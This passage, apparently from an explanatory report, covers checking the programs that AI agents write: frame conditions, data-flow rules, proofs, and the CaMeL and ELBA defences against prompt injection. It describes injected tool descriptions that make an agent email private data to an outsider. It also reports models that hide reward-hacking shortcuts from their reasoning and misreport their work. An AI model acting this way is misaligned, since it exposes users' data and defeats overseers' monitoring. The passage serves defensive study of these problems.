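Now the checker rejects the program because it can find a case that breaks the specification, which is any folder with a third text file. A program that deletes foo.txt and bar.txt by name would pass, but only if the tool's description also has a frame condition. Otherwise the checker couldn't rule out that `delete_file("foo.txt")` also removes notes.txt.

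The example therefore needs a frame condition in both the tool's description and the program's specification, but Meijer adds it only to the description. He writes that the `*.txt` program now fails, but under the conditions as printed it would still pass, since both files are gone and every file outside the pattern remains. His formula also contains a variable, `f`, that he never introduces. A checker would catch that error, as it would catch the three unconnected names for one folder in the file-conversion program. It would not catch the missing frame condition, because a specification without it is still valid, though it permits more than the user wanted.

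Even together, the two conditions restrict only which files exist. AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Meijer, describes how Claude Code ran a command that emptied one of his files without deleting it while he was preparing his slides. To prevent that, the specification would need a third condition, that the contents of all other files stay the same.

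### No path from the inbox to an outsider

A checker can also follow data through a program. Meijer's rule for email has a source (the result of fetching mail), a destination (the body of an outgoing email) and a condition (the recipient is outside the company). The checker rejects a program if it contains a path from the source to the destination and the condition holds.

Earlier, a poisoned tool description led the model to add a step that emailed Michelle's summary to an outsider. The checker would label that program roughly like this:

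```
emails  = fetch_mail()                  private
summary = summarize_emails(emails)      private, since it came from emails
send_email("outsider", summary)         not allowed
return summary
```

The checker ignores the step's reassuring description. It also doesn't need details of how the summary is made, because it treats anything computed from private data as private. This rule is cautious enough that the checker would also reject a program that told an outside supplier how many messages Michelle had received that week, although that number reveals very little.

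The rule has gaps as well. It covers only the body of an email, so if the tool also accepted attachments, a program could attach the summary without breaking the rule. If the program looks up the recipient's address during the run, the checker can't determine in advance whether the address belongs to an outsider. The system then has to reject the program or check the address just before sending. Meijer expects that some checks during the run will remain. Java, for example, checks a program before it runs, but it must still check during the run whether the program tries to read the eleventh item in a list of ten.

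### A plan that cannot get a proof

AI Engineer's write-up includes a small example in Lean, a programming language in which people can also write mathematical proofs. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. In plain English, the example is:

```
A plan is one of these:
    done(answer)
    read_file(path), followed by another plan
    remove_file(path), followed by another plan

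A plan has a "no deletion" proof if it is:
    done(answer)
    read_file(path), and the plan that follows has a proof
        whatever the file contains
```

The agent can write a plan that includes `remove_file`, but no rule provides a proof for such a plan. The system can refuse to run any plan without a proof.

In the example, the agent has to read a file and report how many characters it contains. The proof first shows that the plan begins by reading a file, then that the rest of the plan only returns an answer, whatever the file contains. If the plan deleted the file when it was empty, the proof would fail, because it has to cover every possible content.

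For such a simple rule, searching the plan for `remove_file` would work almost as well. Proofs are more useful for a rule like the one about foo.txt and bar.txt, where the program is supposed to delete something and its safety depends on which file it deletes.

### Proof-carrying code

In the talk, Meijer says he is "just stealing" an idea from the 1990s called proof-carrying code. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) cites George Necula's 1997 paper of that name. The supplier of a program also provides a proof that it is safe, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. The recipient therefore doesn't have to trust the supplier, which in the case of agents is the model.

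This works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Meijer compares a proof to a banknote, which is hard to make but easy to verify. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is therefore an ideal job for language models. If the model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) is more sceptical. It argues that if an AI's proof is short enough for people to inspect, they could have checked the work without it, and if it is too long, they have to trust the AI. But people don't need to read the proof if they trust the checker, a small program that experts can examine once. They do need to read the statement being proved, which the same paper warns may be wrong.

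### What the rules cost

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a working agent built on similar principles. One model writes the whole program before seeing any outside data. Another model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text such as web pages and extracts what the program needs. The interpreter tracks where each value came from, so it can block a tool call that would break a rule.

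Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) compared CaMeL with their own system, ELBA, in *Language-Based Agent Control*. They used 21 tasks involving the messaging service Slack from AgentDojo, a common test of whether agents can do their work while resisting prompt injections. The table combines the results for four models, so each cell covers 84 attempts.

| System | Tasks completed without rules | Tasks completed with rules |
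|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 61 (73%) | 20 (24%) |
| ELBA | 64 (76%) | 37 (44%) |

ELBA lets the agent look at results and write further programs, while CaMeL makes it write the whole program in advance. Without rules, this difference had little effect. The rules had a much larger effect, reducing the number of tasks CaMeL completed by two thirds because they also blocked legitimate actions. The comparison between the two systems is less reliable than the comparison of each system with and without rules, because Zhou and colleagues designed ELBA and the systems used different rules.

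The models resisted all of the benchmark's attacks even without rules, so on this test the rules had a downside and no visible benefit. Zhou and colleagues then simulated a worst case in which part of the agent obeyed every planted instruction. ELBA blocked all 2,940 attacks with rules, but between 16% and 42% succeeded without them, depending on the model. Whether the rules are worth using depends on how likely a model is to be fooled and how much harm it could do.

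A narrow rule may have much smaller drawbacks. In another test, an agent had to compile lists of academic papers, taking every entry from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. ELBA enforces this rule with types, which are labels that determine how a program may use a value. Only the function that fetches entries from DBLP can create a value with the label `Trusted`, and the function that writes to the list accepts only values with that label. The agent can sort and filter entries, but it can't add one that it made up. ELBA produced no false citations among 925, while an ordinary agent with web search produced 19 among 1,002.

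Models also had little trouble writing programs that passed ELBA's type check. On the AgentDojo tasks, they needed an average of 0.13 retries per run and ran out of retries in only 7 of 2,688 runs.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to verify agents, says that most agents generate their plans during a run, and that static analysis can't handle such plans. ELBA partly avoids this problem by checking each new program before running it, under rules at least as strict as those for the previous one. For the Slack tasks, it also has to make some checks during the run. Although the later programs don't exist yet, a person can approve in advance a rule that will apply to all of them.

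A checker can work even without an agent program. *AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses the trace of an ordinary agent as it grows and checks each tool call before it runs. The paper reports that this reduced the success rate of attacks to 3%, while the agent completed only about 1% fewer tasks. But no program specifies which data each call depends on, so the system has to infer it.

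### What a proof covers

A proof shows that the program obeys the stated rule, provided that the interpreter follows the program and the tools work as described. AI Engineer points out that an interpreter could secretly delete files whenever a plan called for reading one. The proof in the Lean example shows that the plan contains no deletion, but not that the agent should be reading the file or that it will keep the contents private.

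Proofs can cover the interpreter too. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents an agent interpreter written in Lean, with machine-checked proofs about how it controls information flow. Tools are harder to cover because they often belong to other companies. Wang and colleagues assume that tools behave as specified, but Shi and colleagues found that about one in ten tool descriptions did not match the tool's code.

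In conventional software, what the checker examines may also differ from the program. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a case in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used data store. Claude essentially reproduced a model from the appendix of a well-known paper. Claude's model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Agent programs can avoid this problem if the checker examines the same text that the interpreter runs.

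Machine checks cannot avoid the problem of a specification that is true but useless. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, give an example from algebra. If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 9 × 5 = 45. Researchers gave an AI system the false claim that 3ˣ⁺² = 51 and asked it to translate the claim into Lean. The system added that x is a natural number (a whole number that isn't negative). No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the claim never applies, and Lean will accept a proof of it. A rule protecting every file in the folder "Reciepts" would be useless in the same way if the real folder is called "Receipts", because every program that deletes receipts would pass.

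### When nobody can write the rule

Some requirements are too vague to check. In his talk, Meijer gives the example of requiring a model's answer to be "safe", which is not a mathematical property. *What TLA+ can and can't check* (Wayne, 2026) makes the same point about TLA+, a popular tool for verifying software designs: "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify".

A learned classifier doesn't need a formal definition of a dangerous command. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study of Claude Code testers without one. It can also detect mistakes that nobody anticipated. In a case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier detected the mismatch, which a static checker would have done only if someone had already written a rule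 about billing roles.

But a classifier offers no guarantee. After Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, Anthropic improved it and reduced the share it missed from 12% to 7%. The attacks were designed to defeat the classifier, so it may miss a smaller share in normal use. A static checker that works correctly catches every violation of its rule, but it checks nothing else.

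A checker could reduce the number of permission prompts. Zhou and colleagues cite an argument that the user doesn't need to approve an action that passes the rules. But rules as strict as ELBA's could still lead to many prompts. ELBA completed about 40% fewer Slack tasks with its rules in place, and a user might have to step in for each task it could no longer complete.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

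Proofs used to take far too much expert work for everyday software. Tolmach and Klaus mention seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code that took experts years to specify and verify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) suggests that this is changing. Anthropic worked with a company called Theorem and had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use.

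According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs built from these libraries. They address whether each program finishes without crashing or misusing memory, for any input under 64 megabytes. They assume the processor and operating system behave as the researchers modelled them.

*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. A test program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. At a fast 1,500 lines an hour, one person would need about 60 working years to read all the proofs. Nobody has to read them, because a program checks them. The work also found hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

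The project shows that writing proofs now takes much less effort, but it avoided most of the work of writing specifications. The libraries already had tests that fed them large numbers of inputs and checked for crashes, and OpenNET reports that the project converted these tests into specifications automatically. "Don't crash" is also a sensible requirement for almost any library, but a library could meet it and still return the wrong answer every time.

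Michelle's email rule is similar, because her company can write it once and apply it to every program. But the requirement to delete foo.txt and bar.txt and nothing else applies to only one request. Someone has to write a new specification for each such request, and if the model writes it, the user has to check that it matches what they meant.

### A language for machines

In 2025, Meijer wanted subject experts to be able to read the programs that machines write, and designed Universalis for them. But in his 2026 talk, he argued that since machines write the program, run it and prove it safe, "we should stop designing languages for humans". According to AI Engineer, a language not designed for humans can make effects explicit and proofs easy to check, even if most users would find it incomprehensible.

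This is partly a change of emphasis. Meijer's 2025 article on email already relied on a checker for safety, and software could still use fixed rules to translate a program from a language designed for machines into a readable version.

The evidence on human readers supports the newer view when someone can state the requirement in advance. Fatigue doesn't affect a checker, and a checker doesn't rely on a program's description to determine what the program does.

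People don't state all of their requirements. A checker could prove that Michelle's receipts program deletes only messages more than 30 days old, and she would still lose the receipts she needs for her tax return. To catch such a mistake, she has to see the number 30 in a form she can read, whether in the program or in the specification.

### Is a specification easier to judge?

If people no longer read the program, they have to read the specification, so machine checking helps only if specifications are shorter or clearer than programs. The email rule is much shorter than the programs it covers, since a few lines can apply to thousands of them. In the deletion example, the one-line program is shorter than its specification, which needs at least two conditions, and a third to protect the contents of other files. A correct program would just delete foo.txt and then bar.txt, which is easier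 to read than any of those conditions.

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can judge formal specifications. Its 62 participants received a short introduction and then saw games of capture the flag on a grid. Each game came with a specification that restricted how a team of robots could move. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it.

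They were right 45% of the time, compared with an average of 33% for random guessing among three answers. They usually recognised specifications that guaranteed a win, but were wrong more often than right when a specification allowed the team to lose. Readers of the first condition in the deletion example face the same difficulty, because the requirement is reasonable and they have to imagine a bad result that it would also permit.

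Neither translating the formulas into English nor presenting them as a decision tree made a measurable difference. People who knew more about formal methods did somewhat better but also tended to be overconfident. These specifications were full of positions and times, so they were probably harder than a rule about two files. Still, Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that claimed such specifications were easy for people to interpret, and none had tested this on anyone but the authors.

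Professionals report similar problems. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), done at the engineering company Bosch, 44% of participants found formal notation hard to understand and 34% found it easy. Even among the 11 experts, five found it hard and three easy. One practitioner interviewed for *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025) said that "specifications are harder to understand than the code".

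*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes a planned experiment in which readers will answer questions about specifications, one of which will contain a deliberately wrong clause. But the experiment will compare two formal languages, so it won't show whether people are better at judging a specification than at judging the program it covers.

Users may not have to read formal conditions. Some practitioners in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* check their specifications against concrete test cases, and an agent could do this for its user. In the deletion example, it could invent a folder containing foo.txt, bar.txt and notes.txt, and look for the worst result that the specification allows. If the specification includes only the first condition, that result is an empty folder, which even a user who had never seen a formal specification could tell was wrong.

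## What does the program reveal about the model that wrote it?

A person or a checker can approve a program without any information about why the model wrote it. The reason hardly matters if the only decision is whether to run that program, but it matters much more for predicting what the same agent will do next week.

Suppose Michelle asks her agent to get her receipts ready for her accountant, and the model writes:

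```
for message in list_mail(folder="Receipts"):
    save_copy(message, to="Shared/Tax")
```

A model that understood Michelle's request might write this program, but so might a model following a planted instruction to put financial documents where an outsider could collect them. The text and its effects would be the same. If Michelle knows who can open the shared folder, she can decide whether to run the program, whatever led the model to write it. But she can't tell from the program what the model will write next. A model following the planted instruction might copy her bank statements as soon as another request gave it the chance.

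### Harmless one at a time

Several programs can also have an effect together that can't be seen in any one of them. Suppose the agent backs up the payroll to a folder called Team on Monday. On Thursday, it gives an outside designer access to Team so the designer can see the project schedule. Each program has a sensible purpose, but together they give the designer access to everyone's salary. When Michelle approves Thursday's program, she sees only the line about access.

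The model may have forgotten about Monday's program, or it may have planned both steps, and the programs would look the same in either case. A checker that tracked private data across programs could reject Thursday's program without determining which happened, but only if someone had given it a rule about salaries.

Reading many programs provides some evidence about the model. If it writes a harmful program with probability p each time, the chance of n harmless programs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 100 harmless programs, p could still be 3%, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. At that rate, an agent that writes ten programs a day would produce a harmful one about every three days. This calculation assumes that future requests resemble past ones and that the reader would have recognised a harmful program.

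### Replacing the network with a program

One way to avoid the problem is to stop using the network once it has helped produce a program. By 2018, researchers were trying this in reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score. They call the rule that picks an action for each situation a policy. A trained network's policy depends on a huge number of numerical weights that nobody can read, so the researchers look for a small program that behaves in much the same way and let the program act instead.

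Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a car-racing simulator. They first trained a network to drive. Then they outlined the kinds of program they would allow and searched for one whose outputs were close to the network's on a set of example situations. An early program might get into situations the network never had, such as heading for a wall, so they let each program drive, recorded the situations it met, and added these to the examples along with the network's responses. Without this step, the search found no program that could finish the race.

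In simplified notation, the program for acceleration is:

```
if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line:  target = 0.44
otherwise:                                      target = 0.40
acceleration =  3.97 * (target - rpm)
             +  0.01 * (sum of the last five values of target - rpm)
             + 48.79 * (previous rpm - rpm)
```

Here `rpm` is the engine speed. A reader can see that acceleration depends on only two of the car's 29 sensors. A numerical search chose the number 48.79, so the program doesn't show why it is a good one.

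The program was slower than the network, taking 61.6 seconds per lap on one track compared with the network's 54.3, and 159 seconds on a harder track compared with 110. But it finished on all four tracks that neither had driven before, while the network crashed on every one. Verma and colleagues did not test whether people could understand the program, and wrote that interpretability "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments".

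*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses decision trees, in which a series of yes-or-no questions about the situation leads to an action. Its method, VIPER, keeps the trees smaller by giving more weight to situations where a wrong action would have worse consequences. A tree with 769 nodes (questions and actions together) played the video game Pong perfectly, while a method without the weighting needed 7,967. A tree with a single question could balance a pole on a moving cart. The tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and scored about 4% less than the neural network it was extracted from.

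Software can check such trees quickly. In a simplified version of Pong, a checker found that a 31-node tree could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. Bastani and colleagues added one question at the top of the tree, and the checker then proved the tree would never lose.

The original network didn't make this mistake, although it may have made others that nobody found. A program that imitates a network is therefore reliable evidence only about itself. If the tree plays the game, people can read it to see how the game will go. But if the network keeps playing and people read the tree as an explanation, they may worry about a fault that only the tree has and miss one in the network.

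### Can people follow the replacement?

*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a test in which participants receive a policy and predict what the agent would do in five situations. Researchers call the ability to do this simulatability. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes working out a single action from reading the whole policy. The trees in the Pong experiment were at most 16 questions deep, so a person could find the 769-node tree's next move with at most 16 comparisons, but would have to read all 384 questions to know everything it might do.

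Kohler and colleagues produced about 40,000 small policies by imitating trained networks. The policies almost always matched the networks on simple control tasks but fell short on average on simulated robots and Atari games. To compare so many policies, the researchers measured computing time and file size instead of testing people. They also criticised earlier papers for calling policies interpretable without evaluating whether they were.

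The best form for a policy seems to depend on the reader. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), people with little computing experience predicted an agent's actions better from a modified text description than from a tree or a program. More experienced people leaned towards trees and programs. This fits what Zi and colleagues found with beginners reading Python.

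A program's size can also make it hard to understand. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) describes deeper programs as performing better but being harder to understand, and limits its own programs to a depth of four.

Sometimes the program replaces only part of the network. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) turns the policies of game-playing networks into decision trees and other simple models. But a network still has to reduce the picture on the screen to the 16 numbers the tree uses. A person could follow a question such as "is number 7 above 0.3?" without knowing what number 7 measures.

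### Rules that a language model proposes

A language model can also write a rule that people use without the model. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, did this for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. They gave a model 100 labelled examples and had it write at most five Python programs. They ran these on 100 examples the model hadn't seen, kept the program with the fewest errors, and measured its accuracy on another 10,000.

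In one task, the program had to decide whether 100-digit numbers were prime. GPT-5-Thinking, which could use tools while writing the program, produced one that was right every time. When the same model labelled numbers directly, it was right 62% of the time. Its programs were perfect on 10 of the 13 artificial tasks, but no better than guessing when the labels came from a cryptographic function designed to scramble its input. On five ordinary data sets, on subjects such as income and diabetes, the method scored between 1.9 percentage points below and 1.4 points above the best alternative.

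The held-out test works whatever the model's reasons were. Suppose the model writes k programs, the researchers test them on m examples, and the model is likely enough to write at least one with an error rate of ε or less. Singhal and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen program's error rate is at most

ε + 2√(ln(4k/δ) / 2m).

With five programs, 100 examples and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 0.35, so the guarantee is weak. With 10,000 examples it falls to about 0.035. The guarantee covers only new examples drawn from the same source as the test examples.

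Reading the program can reveal faults that testing might miss. Suppose a bank screened loan applications with one of these programs, and one line of the program approved anyone named Ivor Pell. A test on 10,000 applications would probably not include anyone with that name, but a person reading the program would notice the line.

Michelle could use the same approach for a recurring task, such as by saving a program that files her receipts and running it every month. The model can't change the program between runs, and what she learned by reading it remains true as long as the tools stay the same. But people mostly want agents for new requests, and each of those needs the model again.

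### Can written reasoning explain the program?

The reasoning that a model writes before a program could supply what the program leaves out, if it reflects what actually drives the model.

Google has estimated how training can affect whether a model mentions its shortcuts. Its models sometimes take shortcuts to earn a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that recognises a test and returns the expected answer. In a small training run described in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end, according to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in its reasoning, while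 signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, so the penalty probably caused the change.

Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought that shortcuts were becoming less common. If the number of shortcuts actually rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so its reasoning remained useful for finding them. The run was not part of any production model, so the rates in Google's released models may differ.

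OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* had already reported a similar effect. Moderate training against shortcuts visible in their reasoning improved the agents, but too much of this training taught them to hide their intent while still taking shortcuts.

Even without such a penalty, the reasoning may not contain an explanation. *why do models task game* examined cases in which models misrepresented their work and often found no planned deception. DeepSeek v4 Pro, for example, used rough calculations to convince itself that it might have succeeded. Its report was wrong, but a reader would have found no hidden purpose in its reasoning.

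The reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better initial training and some design changes made models better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could make them better at controlling what they write. OpenAI concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers already see less visible reasoning in OpenAI's Astra. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

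A model can take a shortcut without mentioning it, but it can't send an email without a step in its program that does so, as long as conventional software runs the program and the agent has no other way to use its tools. Training could still make that step harder to notice. If developers rewarded a model whenever users approved its programs, it might learn to use reassuring names or to spread a harmful procedure over several days. Google's result doesn't show that this would happen, but it is a reason to be careful about using approvals in training.

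### Using programs to study the model

Interpretability research tries to explain how a network's internal calculations produce its output. Reading a program can't show this, because different calculations can produce the same text, as in the example of the receipts for the accountant. But programs are useful for experiments on what influences a model, since a model can write hundreds of them and nobody has to run any.

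The extra step in the program emailed Michelle's summary to an outsider. An expert who suspected that a sentence in the mail tool's description caused this could have the model write the program 100 times with the sentence and 100 times without it. If 80 programs in the first group and none in the second had the extra step, the sentence would almost certainly be the cause. This would be better evidence than the model's own explanation, and Michelle could act on it by removing the tool.

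The experiment would not show how the network turned the sentence into a step, or which other sentences would have the same effect. The expert would have to think of other sentences before testing them. A model that recognised that it was being tested might also write different programs from the ones it writes for Michelle.
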